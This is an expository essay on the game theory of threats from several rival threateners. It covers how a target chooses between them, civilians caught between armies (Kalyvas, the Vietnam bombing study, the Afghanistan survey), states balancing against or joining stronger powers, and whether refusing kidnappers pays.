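# Rival Threateners: How a Target Chooses Between Them and Whether They Can Form Stable Coalitions

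## What is a threat, and what changes when there are several threateners?

A threat is an announcement that a punishment will follow unless the hearer meets a demand. Robbers, trade unions, creditors and governments all make threats. Economists and political scientists have studied them since the 1950s, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The usual model has one threatener and one target, but many real targets face several threateners. A shopkeeper may face two gangs, a small state may lie between two powers that both want its allegiance, and a farmer in a civil war may fear reprisals from either army for feeding the other. Rival threateners also affect one another. They can try to outdo each other in severity, fight, pool their threats, or agree on who collects from whom. Theorists have been slow to study such rivalries. *Putting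 Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a survey of how states use trade and finance as weapons, still listed models with several dominant powers among the work that remains to be done.

The threatener makes the threat, and the target must respond to it (in formal models, these are usually the "principal" and the "agent"). The compliance cost is what the target loses by doing what the threatener demands. The threatener's punishment power is the largest loss he can credibly impose on the target.

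### Threats, warnings and promises

Most of the vocabulary goes back to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling defines a threat as an assertion that one will respond to the other party's misbehaviour by doing something one would plainly prefer not to do once the misbehaviour had happened. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, Schelling suggests the word "warning", because the householder would want to call them anyway. A warning only conveys true information about what the speaker will want to do, whereas a threat needs something more to make it believable, since the trespasser can see that a sensible householder would rather not shoot anybody.

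In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968, first given as a lecture in 1959) reduced a threat to two choices for each side. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can punish or accept. Once the victim resists, the threat has failed, and carrying out the punishment usually leaves the threatener worse off too. So threats have what Ellsberg called a "built-in implausibility", which the threatener has to overcome.

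He does so by commitment, which is any arrangement that takes away his option of backing down or makes it worse for him. A driver who accelerates until he can no longer stop has committed himself, and the other driver, if he notices, has to yield. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to maintain for the many accidents it will handle later. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, sorts these devices into those that reduce the threatener's freedom of action, those that change his future payoffs, and those that create a risk neither side fully controls. A threat is credible when the target has reason to expect the punishment, whether because of commitment, reputation or the threatener's own interest. The last case is what Schelling calls a warning, but a target who believes the punishment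 will come faces the same decision either way, so the ordinary habit of calling both threats does little harm.

To work, most threats need a promise, which is a commitment that the other party can hold you to or release you from. If a kidnapper will kill the hostage in any case, his threat gives nobody a reason to pay the ransom. Schelling gives an example in which the target would get 5 if nobody threatened him. The threatener can cut this to 1 if the target defies him, but he would also be tempted to leave a compliant target with 0, so the target defies him. The threat works only if the threatener binds himself to leave a compliant target with 4.

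Promises and threats differ in when their maker has to act on them. Someone who makes a promise has to deliver if it succeeds, whereas a threatener has to act only if the threat fails, when he must choose between breaking his word and carrying out a punishment that leaves him worse off too. (Preparing the threat may take resources in either case, such as buying a gun.) Threats are therefore easier to exaggerate. If I promise twice what was needed to persuade you, I have wasted half of it, but if I threaten twice what was needed and you comply, I lose nothing by the excess.

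Making a threat is harmless to the threatener only if nothing goes wrong, and Schelling works out what follows when something might. Suppose that compliance gives the threatener 1 and the target 0, unpunished defiance gives the target 1 and the threatener 0, and punishment leaves the target with −X and the threatener with −Y. Suppose also that the threat has a probability P of failing for some unrelated reason, such as a message that never arrives. The threatener can announce that he will punish defiance with probability π instead of with certainty. The target then prefers to comply as long as π is greater than 1/(1 + X), and the threatener's expected payoff is 1 − P − PπY. If X and Y are both 9 and P is 0.2, a threat of certain punishment is worth −1 to the threatener, who would do better to make no threat. A threat to punish with a probability just over 0.1 is still enough to make the target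 prefer to comply, and it is worth about 0.6 to the threatener. The risk of failure therefore gives the threatener a reason for moderation even if he cares nothing for the target.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, which matters for measuring power. Schelling made this point in reply to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had held the popular view that a plausible threat must hurt the target more. His example was a threat to smash an old car with a new one, which works if the old car's owner believes it. The harm to the threatener affects whether he can commit himself and how much he loses if the threat fails. Once the target believes the threat, only the target's own losses affect the target's decision.

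### One threatener

A target facing a single threatener compares the compliance cost with the punishment it expects for refusing, and complies if the compliance cost is no larger. A threatener with punishment power 3, whom the target fully believes, can therefore force any concession with a compliance cost of up to 3, but no more. At exactly 3 the target is indifferent, and modelers usually assume it complies, since the threatener could always ask for slightly less. Clayton and colleagues base their account of economic coercion between states on the same comparison, which they call the participation constraint. Slack is how much better the target fares by complying than by refusing, and the threatener can raise his demand until no slack is left.

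Doubt shrinks the number. Let K be the punishment, p the chance that it follows a refusal and q the chance that it comes even though the target complied. Refusing costs the target pK on average, and complying costs c + qK, where c is the compliance cost. So the target complies when

c ≤ (p − q)K.

If the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the threatener will punish refusal, and trusts him to spare those who comply, a punishment of 3 can force concessions of up to 1.5. The chance of punishment after compliance, q, also matters. Schelling's example is a watchdog that sometimes bites people who were not trespassing, which weakens the incentive to keep off the grass. If a punishment of 3 has a 90% chance of following refusal and a 10% chance of following compliance, the largest concession it can force is 2.4.

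The ceiling applies to what the target loses, which may have little to do with what the threatener gains. The target might lose almost nothing by signing a document that could be worth a fortune to the threatener, or lose a great deal by burning family portraits, which may benefit nobody. The loss should also be measured after the target has done what it can to reduce it. Clayton and colleagues point out that sanctions on Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine did less damage than they might have, because Russia could sell to China and India.

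Because a successful threat uses nothing up, the same punishment can be used to threaten many people. Schelling imagines a man with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty people. They could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six people and could decide which six, but six bullets are enough as long as nobody wants to go first.

### Withheld benefits as punishments

Some threateners threaten to withdraw help rather than do damage. Clayton and colleagues recount that during the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to stop supporting Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to pull its troops out. Withdrawing that support could be seen as a punishment or as just the end of a favour.

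Whether we call something a threat or a reward makes no difference to the target's immediate decision. Suppose a patron gives a client 3 a year and says the money will stop unless the client changes its policy. Refusing is punished by a loss of 3 if we compare it with a year with aid, and complying is rewarded with a gain of 3 if we compare it with a year without aid. Either way, the client is 3 better off complying, before subtracting what it loses by changing the policy, so it will comply if that loss is less than 3. Clayton and colleagues list withholding aid among the threats and providing it among the positive inducements. Slantchev treats the starting point as something the strategist can choose. He advises a strategist who wants to deter an opponent to make the existing situation pleasant, so that the response to misbehaviour is a punishment. If the strategist wants the opponent to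 do something new, he recommends making the existing situation unpleasant, so that relief is the reward.

The choice of baseline does matter for other questions. A patron who stops paying saves money, so his threat may need no special commitment, and he has to keep paying when the client obeys. Targets also prepare differently. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, firms that expect a foreign power to cut off their purchases or sales move production home in advance, while the prospect of aid changes their plans much less. A victim of extortion would be glad to see the extortionist vanish, but a client would hardly want to lose its patron. Targets usually benefit from having another patron, but not from having another extortionist.

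### Equilibrium

With more than two parties, it is harder to predict what anyone will do, because each choice depends on guesses about the others. The standard tool is the equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1951 as a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic justification for using it. If everyone expected behaviour that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would do better by acting differently, so the expectation could not last.

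Even a single threat can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose the target loses 2 by complying and 3 if punished, and the threatener loses 1 by punishing. In one equilibrium, the threatener plans to punish refusal and the target complies. The target would lose more by refusing, and the threatener gains nothing by changing a plan he never has to carry out. In another, the target refuses and the threatener does not punish. Only the second survives if we require every plan to be worth carrying out when the time comes, a requirement that later theorists added and whose origins Myerson traces in part to Schelling's examples. Commitment can restore the first by changing the threatener's payoffs or removing his choice, so that he really would punish. Where several equilibria remain, custom, history or a recognised leader may determine which one people expect and therefore play.

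### Several threateners

Add a second threatener, and the target needs to know how the demands fit together as well as how large the punishments are.

Suppose a café owner has two groups of regulars. One group will stop coming if he lets dogs in, and the other will stop coming if he keeps them out. The demands conflict, so he can't obey one group without defying the other. He could avoid a single group's threat by complying, but now he will lose customers unless one of the groups is bluffing, even if he doesn't care whether dogs are allowed. The threateners' situation changes too, because at least one group won't get what it demanded and will have to find another café or back down.

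Now suppose a student has two flatmates. One will change the wifi password unless he does the washing-up, and the other will stop lending him her car unless he buys the groceries. These are additive demands, because he can meet both and each adds to what he gives up. If each flatmate has a punishment power of 3 and the punishments are separate, the one-threatener rule applies to each, so together they can extract up to 6, even if neither knows about the other. Threateners can extract less than the sum when their punishments overlap. If two people threaten to break the same window, worth 3 to its owner, he will not give up more than 3 in total, because he can only lose the window once.

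The last situation is easy to confuse with either of these. Two men on the same street each offer to "mind" parked cars, with the understanding that unminded cars get scratched, and each says that the street is his alone. A driver could pay both, so the payments might be additive. But the men cannot both have the exclusive right to collect, and they are quarrelling with each other over that right, with the driver as more or less the object of the quarrel.

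A small game that Myerson designed to explain property rights also fits this quarrel. Two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99. If only one claims, he gets it; if both claim, they fight and each loses 1; a player who defers gets nothing. In one equilibrium the first player claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. Each amounts to a shared understanding about who owns the asset. In a third equilibrium, neither has a recognised right and both choose at random, claiming 99 times in 100. They then fight about 98 per cent of the time, and conflict reduces each player's expected gain to zero. The game fits extortion only partly, because a driver, unlike an asset, can choose. He can pay one man to keep the other away, or park somewhere else.

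Real cases change from one of these situations to another. If the two car-minders come to tolerate each other and both charge the driver, their demands become additive. If each starts scratching the cars of anyone who pays the other, the driver faces conflicting demands.

Much of the theory of rival threateners depends on which situation the target is in, as the effect of a merger shows. Suppose one threatener can inflict a loss of 3 and the other a loss of 2, and that these powers add up if they join forces. If their demands conflict, meeting either one means a loss of 1, and both threateners keep their word, the target does best to obey the stronger and suffer the weaker one's punishment, for a total loss of 3. A merged threatener that settled on one of the two demands would reduce the loss to 1, but it could also use its combined power to demand as much as 5. If the demands are additive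 and the punishments separate, the rivals could already take 5 between them, so merging changes the total only if they want a single, indivisible concession, worth 4 for example, that neither could have forced alone. If the rivals were fighting over the right to collect, a merger spares the target the crossfire and the risk of paying twice, but it also removes the one party that had a reason to protect the target from the other.

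## Which threatener should a target obey, and which do people obey?

Suppose two armies, A and B, are fighting over a district, and each has announced that it will punish anyone who helps the other. A villager has to help one of them. He expects the winner to carry out its threat and the loser to be gone. Let s be the chance that A wins, D_A the loss that A would inflict on those who helped B, and D_B the loss that B would inflict on those who helped A. If he helps A, he suffers only when B wins, so his expected loss is (1 − s)D_B. If he helps B, his expected loss is sD_A. When the two armies ask for equally costly help, he should help A only if

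sD_A > (1 − s)D_B.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and would inflict a loss of 10, while B would inflict a loss of 30. Helping A carries an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 = 12, and helping B carries one of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The villager does better to help B, even though B will probably lose. Helping A becomes the better choice only when s, A's chance of winning, rises above D_B/(D_A + D_B), which here is 0.75. B's punishment is three times as severe as A's, so A has to be more than three times as likely to win as B.

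B can also demand more than A and still be obeyed. If the demands differ in burden, the villager adds the burden of each to the danger of obeying it. In the example, the burden of B's demand can exceed that of A's by up to 6 before he switches to A. Even if A wants a sack of rice and B wants two sacks and a week of carrying ammunition, the villager could still be right to obey B.

### Reach and aim

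Armies in a civil war seldom wait for victory before they punish people. The villager then needs to know how likely each army is to reach him, and how well it can tell what he did. As with a single threatener, p is the chance that an army punishes someone who defied it, and q the chance that it punishes someone who obeyed. Adding up the dangers on both sides, he should help A if

(p_A − q_A)D_A > (p_B − q_B)D_B.

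Each side of this inequality is the largest concession that one of the armies could force if it were the only threatener. An army's chance of winning the war matters here only if it affects the chance that the army will come to the village and punish someone. A government that will probably win in five years, but whose soldiers visit twice a year, may have less influence than thirty men who sleep in the next valley.

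A severe punishment gives people little reason to obey if it hits the obedient almost as often as the disobedient. Suppose A shells villages it suspects, and each victim loses 30. If the shelling hits 50% of B's helpers and 45% of A's, the pull of A's threat is only (0.50 − 0.45) × 30 = 1.5. B burns houses, and each victim loses 20. If B burns the houses of 30% of A's helpers and, by mistake, 5% of its own, the pull of its threat is (0.30 − 0.05) × 20 = 5. A villager should therefore help B, even though A does more damage.

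### Staying neutral, and serving both

He might prefer to help nobody. In the simpler case where only the winner punishes, each army might inflict on neutrals the same fraction n of what it inflicts on its enemy's helpers. Either army could win and punish a neutral, so his expected loss is n(sD_A + (1 − s)D_B), or 18n with the numbers above. If the armies spare neutrals, n is 0 and he loses nothing, since he also avoids what he would lose by helping. If they treat neutrals as enemies, n is 1 and his expected loss is 18, which is worse than joining either army.

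If we ignore what the target saves by not helping, neutrality beats helping B only if n is below a third. Neutrality is most attractive when the two dangers are equal, but even then n must be below a half. So armies can make neutrality a bad choice without treating neutrals as harshly as enemies.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) describes armed groups that want civilians to help only them. These groups would rather have a little exclusive help than let people stay neutral or deal with both sides. At a minimum, they insist that nobody betray them to the enemy. Most civilians would rather stay out of the conflict. Kalyvas cites a rule of thumb that about 5% of a population actively supports either side, and a study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 in which strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7%.

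Staying out of the fighting may also fail to keep people safe. *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) opens with Primo Levi's memory of trying to found a partisan band in the Italian mountains. Outcasts came up from the plain looking for arms, protection or a hiding place. If soldiers kill whomever they can find, a farmer may be safer joining the guerrillas than staying at home, because guerrillas have weapons and experience in hiding.

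Hedging means giving something to both armies, and it is easiest when meeting one side's demands doesn't prevent the target from meeting the other's. Kalyvas describes Valdemora, a village near the front line in the Spanish Civil War. When troops of either side camped in the hills and demanded food, the mayor collected equal amounts from every family and sent it up to them. Troops killed several people in the area who refused, and the villagers thought those people had wasted their lives.

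When each army wants the villager to help it alone, he has to hedge in secret. If the winner finds out with probability h, his expected punishment is 18h, and he also bears two compliance costs. With an extra compliance cost of 1, hedging beats helping B only if h is below 5/18, or about 28%. Hedging therefore depends on the armies being poor at detecting it. In an American officer's account that Kalyvas quotes, a farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could attend an anti-government rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The insurgents would report that 90% of the villagers supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communists.

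### When the targets decide who wins

So far the villager has taken s as given. One villager can hardly change it, but thousands of them supply an army with food, recruits and information, and may well decide the war. Let x be the share of villagers who help A, and suppose for simplicity that A's chance of winning equals x. With punishments of 10 and 30, a villager should help A if he expects more than 75% of the others to do so, and otherwise help B.

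There are then two self-confirming outcomes. If everyone expects the others to help A, they all help A, and A wins. The same is true for B. At the tipping point, where exactly 75% help A, nobody would have a reason to change, but a few defections in either direction would give everyone else a reason to follow.

The tipping point depends on how severe the punishments are. If B raised its punishment from 30 to 90, A would need the support of 90% of the villagers instead of 75%. But if the villagers already expected everyone to help A, the harsher threat would change nothing. Myerson discusses this problem of multiple equilibria, and here it is the targets who have to coordinate. Both armies therefore have reason to publicise their victories and hide their defeats, and Kalyvas says they do. He cites a failed insurgent mortar attack on a Vietnamese village. The local police chief expected the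 story to reach every hamlet by the next day and thought it the worst possible result for the insurgents, because the villagers now had more reason to dislike them but no more reason to fear them.

An army's own strength also matters. Suppose A has foreign troops and would win half the time without any help, so s = 0.5 + 0.5x. The tipping point falls to 50%. If A would win 80% of the time without any help, there is no tipping point, because 0.8 is already more than 0.75. Every villager should then help A, whatever he expects the others to do, even though A needs the help less than its rival does.

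Villages also differ in how exposed they are, and small differences can produce a cascade. Suppose A's punishment is 10 in every village, and A starts with a 50% chance of winning, which rises by 10 percentage points for each of the five villages that joins it. B's garrisons are unevenly spread, so B can punish some villages more severely than others.

| Village | B's punishment for helping A | Chance of victory A needs to win the village over | A's chance when the village decides |
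|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 14 | 58% | 60% |
| 3 | 22 | 69% | 70% |
| 4 | 38 | 79% | 80% |
| 5 | 80 | 89% | 90% |

All five villages go over to A, one after another. If B's punishment in the first village rises from 9 to 11, that village needs a 52% chance of an A victory to switch. It sees only a 50% chance, so it stays with B, and so do the other four. A visitor who watched the cascade might conclude that the villagers preferred A, even though a slightly stronger garrison in one village would have kept all five with B. Kalyvas similarly warns that very fast growth in real insurgencies looks the same whether it comes from widespread grievances or from people following one another.

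### Civilians under two armies

Kalyvas's main claim about civilian behaviour is that the more control an armed group has over an area, the more collaboration it gets there. A group has full control when its troops and officials can move around safely by day and night and its rival's cannot. Kalyvas (2012) calls this the control-collaboration model in a later review, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*. He gives seven reasons for the link, and most of them correspond to a term in the villager's calculation. A group in control can punish people who help the enemy and protect its own helpers from the enemy's reprisals. By registering inhabitants and watching newcomers, it learns who did what, so it punishes fewer people by mistake. It can also offer land or lower rents, which makes obedience more worthwhile, and it looks likely to win.

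The remaining two reasons concern people's loyalties. Young men who grow up under one army tend to join it because nobody around them has done anything else. Outsiders also start to treat everyone in the area as an enemy. Kalyvas cites the Philippine town of Tacloban, which the Japanese garrisoned in the Second World War. Guerrillas assumed that anyone living there was pro-Japanese and threatened to kill them, so the townspeople came to fear the guerrillas.

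Some of his evidence comes from comparing places. In the American Revolution, loyalty to Britain flourished wherever British troops and their allies could enter in force. In the French region of Ille-et-Vilaine in 1795, villages' allegiances depended less on the views they had expressed before the civil war than on the local military balance and their location. Other evidence comes from following the same people as control changed hands. Peasants in Peru's Ene Valley joined the Shining Path after the insurgents took over the valley in 1988, then joined militias against them once the army began to retake it in 1991. A fighter who changed sides in Afghanistan in 2001 said he had joined the Taliban "because they were stronger."

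These cases fit the decision rule, but they don't establish whether control leads to collaboration or the reverse. An army may control an area because people there already wanted to help it, and Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other. He also describes this part of his evidence as anecdotal, and there have been so many wars that one could find many examples to support a different theory.

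Forced resettlement gives a better test, because it changes who controls people without winning their sympathy. During the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese government and the Americans moved many peasants out of insurgent areas into camps. The peasants resented this, and some came to sympathise with the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents. Yet the camps never became a serious security problem, and most of the people in them collaborated with the government. The Viet Cong regarded the camps as a threat and sometimes attacked them. If sympathy had decided whom people helped, there should have been many active insurgents in the camps.

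Grievances still mattered when an armed group gave people a way to act on them. In Mozambique, thousands of people joined the RENAMO insurgents because they hated the new villages the government had moved them into, but they joined only after RENAMO could keep the army out. People in Tanzania disliked similar villages just as much, but no armed group challenged the government there, so their anger never became an insurgency.

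People sometimes became loyal to whoever controlled them, but only after a delay. A small Spanish town that had been divided before the civil war came under Nationalist rule when the war began. The number of people who failed to perform their Easter duties, a rough sign of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear probably explains most of that fall. But the town's next generation was united and Nationalist, so after some years people complied without being threatened.

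There is less direct evidence that people obey a weaker threatener because it is harsher. The closest cases in Kalyvas's book are about whether a threatener was near enough to punish or protect people. According to German reports from occupied Ukraine, villagers who might have collaborated were exposed to partisan reprisals because the nearest garrison was too far away. The German army was far stronger than the partisans, but some villages had yet to see a German soldier. Kalyvas also thinks that when people fear a rival, armed groups would rather be disliked and feared than liked but not feared. His examples suggest that armies act on this preference, but they don't separate the effect of harshness from that of reach.

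Theorists have since tried to explain the armies' choices together with the civilians'. In *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) try to explain both battles and violence against civilians with a single model that combines Kalyvas's theory of control with James Fearon's account of war as a failure of bargaining.

### Bombing in Vietnam

The American military left unusually detailed records of who controlled the South Vietnamese countryside. American advisers living in the districts regularly answered questionnaires about every village and hamlet, and analysts turned the answers into ratings known as the Hamlet Evaluation System.

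Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used these ratings in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* and found that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had. The Viet Cong practised selective violence (choosing victims on individual suspicion) mainly in places where they were dominant but not in full control. This makes sense if killing is a way to enforce threats, because an armed group has few threats to carry out where it has full control and people obey, and nobody to tell it whom to punish where it has no presence. A count of killings is therefore a poor measure of how much people fear an armed group, since the most effective threats may leave no victims.

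American bombing was indiscriminate. It could target an area that the insurgents held but could not spare the government's supporters there, so a villager could expect about the same chance of American punishment whatever he did. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, examined what followed in more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack fell within two kilometres of its centre, and they rated control on a five-step scale from full government to full insurgent control.

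The Americans bombed places the insurgents already held. Hamlets under full insurgent control suffered about ten times as many attacks as those under full government control, so Kocher and colleagues compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, against 51% of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, 39% of the bombed ones had become contested or moved to the government side by December, against about 50% of the unbombed ones.

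Even hamlets with the same rating may differ in ways that attract bombs, so Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that were similar in population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border, earlier control and control in the surrounding district. In the matched data, bombing made a hamlet under full insurgent control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

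They also tried a method meant to deal with hidden differences. They used control in July and August to predict which hamlets the Americans would bomb in September, then tested whether the predicted bombing went with more insurgent control in December, holding September's rating constant. This works only if the July and August ratings have no other connection with December's, and the results give some reason to doubt that. In one version, being bombed raises a hamlet's rating by 9.2 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. A likely explanation is that a single month's rating measured control imperfectly, so the earlier ratings contained extra information about how strong the insurgents really were. Kocher and colleagues ran a standard check on the method and found no problem, but the check compares the July and August ratings with each other, and both would have the same defect.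 The matched comparison is easier to believe, although it can't rule out hidden differences such as fighting on the ground.

The political scientist Jason Lyall reached a different result in a 2009 study of Chechnya, where insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen insurgents were local and loosely organised, so a village could put pressure on them to leave. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support, so no single village could do much about them. If that is right, collective punishment can work when the village as a whole is able to comply by expelling the fighters. The results may instead differ because the two studies measured different things. Attacks may fall because the insurgents have lost an area, or because they control it so completely that they no longer need to attack.

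### Who did the harm

People in Afghanistan minded a loss more or less depending on who inflicted it, unlike the villager in the model, who minds a loss of 10 equally whoever inflicts it. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, studied support for the Taliban and for ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force, in five provinces where most people are Pashtun. According to *Support for Combattants* (2011), an earlier version of the study, Afghan interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages in January and February 2011. ISAF rated nine of the 21 districts as under Taliban control, nine as contested and three as friendly.

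Asking the men which side they supported would have been dangerous, so the interviewers asked about proposals that both sides had publicly endorsed, such as prison reform. Some respondents, chosen at random, heard only the proposal, others were told it came from the Taliban, and others that it came from foreign forces. If people like a proposal more when told it comes from the Taliban, the difference measures support for the Taliban. The method can reveal a group's opinions without any single answer giving away a man's own allegiance.

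In the previous year, 37% of the men or their families had suffered injury or property damage from ISAF, and 33% from the Taliban. Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching gain in support for ISAF. Hanson's research brief on the study, *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, describes the effect of Taliban harm as slight.

Lyall and colleagues explain the difference by intergroup bias, the tendency to excuse one's own group and think the worst of outsiders. Most respondents, like most of the Taliban, were Pashtun. People may also have held the two sides to different standards. ISAF attributed to the Taliban 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010, but the men surveyed reported slightly more harm from ISAF. Part of the gap arises because ISAF did not count property damage systematically. But some villagers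 may have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs because they thought the bombs would not have been there without the foreigners.

Fear could also have contributed. A man whom the Taliban have harmed has learned that they can reach him. That might make him resent them but also reluctant to favour ISAF, even when asked indirectly, with an average of three other people present at the interview. The design reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people who already dislike one side may be quicker to blame it for harm. Hanson notes that Lyall and colleagues give substantial evidence against such explanations, although their method cannot exclude them.

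Help seems to have had less effect than harm. Men who had received aid from ISAF were no more likely to support it than other men, and Taliban services didn't increase support for the Taliban. But harmed men whom ISAF later approached to make amends, usually with a payment of around $2,500, supported it almost as much as men it had never harmed. ISAF approached only 16% of the men it had harmed, and it may have chosen those most likely to forgive it.

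These attitudes don't necessarily determine whom people obey. A villager can hate the foreign soldiers and still tell them where the bombs are if the soldiers live next door and the Taliban have left. Lyall and colleagues think private opinions matter most for acts that are hard to observe, such as passing on an anonymous tip. When neither army can find out what the villager did, both sides of his inequality are close to zero and he can do as he likes. He is freest to follow his loyalties when the threats are weak or about equally strong.

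### States between two powers

Governments face a similar choice, and international relations scholars have long argued about how they decide. A government can balance, which means allying with others against the most threatening state, or bandwagon, which means joining that state. Unlike a villager, a state can often change who wins, which gives it a reason to balance.

Suppose a strong state A and a weaker state B both demand a third state's help. A has a 90% chance of winning if the third state joins it and a 40% chance if the third state joins B. The winner will inflict a loss of 20 on a state that opposed it. The third state's expected loss is 2 if it joins A and 8 if it joins B, so fear of punishment alone would lead it to bandwagon (join the stronger side). But A might also exploit its own allies after winning. If the third state would lose 12 that way, and B would leave its allies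 alone, the expected loss from joining A rises to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 20 = 12.8, while the expected loss from joining B stays at 8. On these numbers, balancing (joining the weaker side) is better whenever the third state would lose more than about 6.7 from A's exploitation. A strong threatener therefore needs a believable promise to spare its followers, as Schelling's kidnapper needs a believable promise to release the hostage.

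The calculation changes if the third state is too small to affect who wins. If A has a 90% chance of winning either way, joining B brings an expected loss of 18, and the third state should join A even though it expects to suffer for it.

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) is the best-known argument for balancing. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. He argued that states respond to threat, which depends on another state's nearness, offensive forces and apparent intentions as well as its total power. He expected mainly weak states and those that could find no allies to bandwagon, which is roughly what the example implies.

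In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller objected that Walt's definition of bandwagoning as giving in to a threat leaves out states that join the stronger side for a share of the winnings. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War for gain in June 1940, when France was close to defeat. Schweller's objection matters a great deal for a general theory of alliances, but less for a target trying to avoid punishment, because Italy joined more by choice than under threat.

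Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) approached the dispute with a formal model in which a third state can also stand aside. Joining the stronger side improves the state's chance of winning, but it must then divide the gains with a more powerful partner. Powell found no general tendency to balance in the model, where states may balance, bandwagon or stand aside, depending on the conditions. Walt's count of Middle Eastern alliances is compatible with this, because the conditions in his cases may have favoured balancing. Such counts also depend on deciding which state was the main threat, which is hard to do without looking at whom the others allied against.

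Governments that depend on both the United States and China often try to avoid choosing. Several in Southeast Asia keep military ties with the United States while trading heavily with China, which specialists also call hedging. Unlike the farmer in Hiep Hoa, they do this openly, so it lasts only while both powers tolerate it. In April 2025, press reports said that Washington would ask its trading partners to limit their dealings with China in return for lower tariffs. China's commerce ministry then warned that it would retaliate against countries that made such deals if they harmed China's interests. A government facing these conflicting demands has to compare the two penalties, each weighted by its likelihood. Either power can punish the government without first defeating the other, so the penalty it chose to risk may come while the rivalry continues.

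## Does it pay to refuse every threatener?

The villager between two armies takes their threats as given and looks for the smaller expected loss. This makes sense if the threats would have come regardless of what he did. But many threateners choose their targets, and they prefer targets who give in. Giving in can be the best response to the current threat but a bad policy, because it brings more threats.

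Suppose a threatener demands 3 and will inflict a loss of 10 on a target that refuses. Considered alone, the demand is worth paying. But if everyone who collects comes back each year, and each year's payments attract one more threatener, the target pays 3 in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and 12 in the fourth, for running totals of 3, 9, 18 and 30. If it had refused the first threatener and the others had then left it alone, it would have lost 10 once, which is less than the total paid by the third year. If it had to suffer the punishment twice before anyone believed it would keep refusing, it would have lost 20, which is less than the total paid by the fourth year.

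A target that expects to close down in two years, or to see only a few more demands, should therefore pay. If paying attracts no new threateners and the same one returns each year, three years of payments cost less than one punishment, and six years of payments cost less than two. Much depends on whether paying attracts new threateners.

Kidnapping provides some evidence that targets benefit from refusing every threatener. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, they estimate 26% to 57% more.

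Violence can also rise after concessions because extremists gain control of the group. In the model in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005), only moderates accept a government's concessions, which leaves the extremists in charge. The model fits political settlements better than ransoms, since a kidnapper who takes the money usually keeps kidnapping. Still, it shows why a rise in attacks after a concession is weak evidence that the concession attracted them.

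### A reputation for refusing

Refusing one threatener and taking the punishment can leave the target better off if it deters later threateners. With the numbers above, refusing costs 7 more than paying, and each threatener deterred saves 3, so a refusal has to deter at least three later threateners to be worth it.

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) raises a difficulty for this reasoning. It describes a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns and would like to deter them by fighting the first few. A target that meets twenty threateners in turn, each of whom sees what happened to the earlier ones, is in the same position. When the twentieth arrives, there are no later threateners to deter, so the target pays 3 rather than lose 10. The nineteenth can work this out, so he knows that refusing him would not affect the twentieth and that the target has no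 reason to refuse him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier threatener, back to the first, so the target pays all twenty, a total of 60.

Selten did not think people would behave like this. In the 1974 working paper of *The Chain Store Paradox*, he called the gap between plausible behaviour and the theory's answer disturbing, and suggested that explaining what people do would need a theory of limited rationality.

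Two later papers showed that a little doubt is enough. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose there is a small chance that the chain store enjoys fighting. Similarly, a threatener's target might be someone who would rather suffer the punishment than pay. An ordinary target then has a reason to imitate the stubborn one, because everyone would know from a single payment that it is ordinary.

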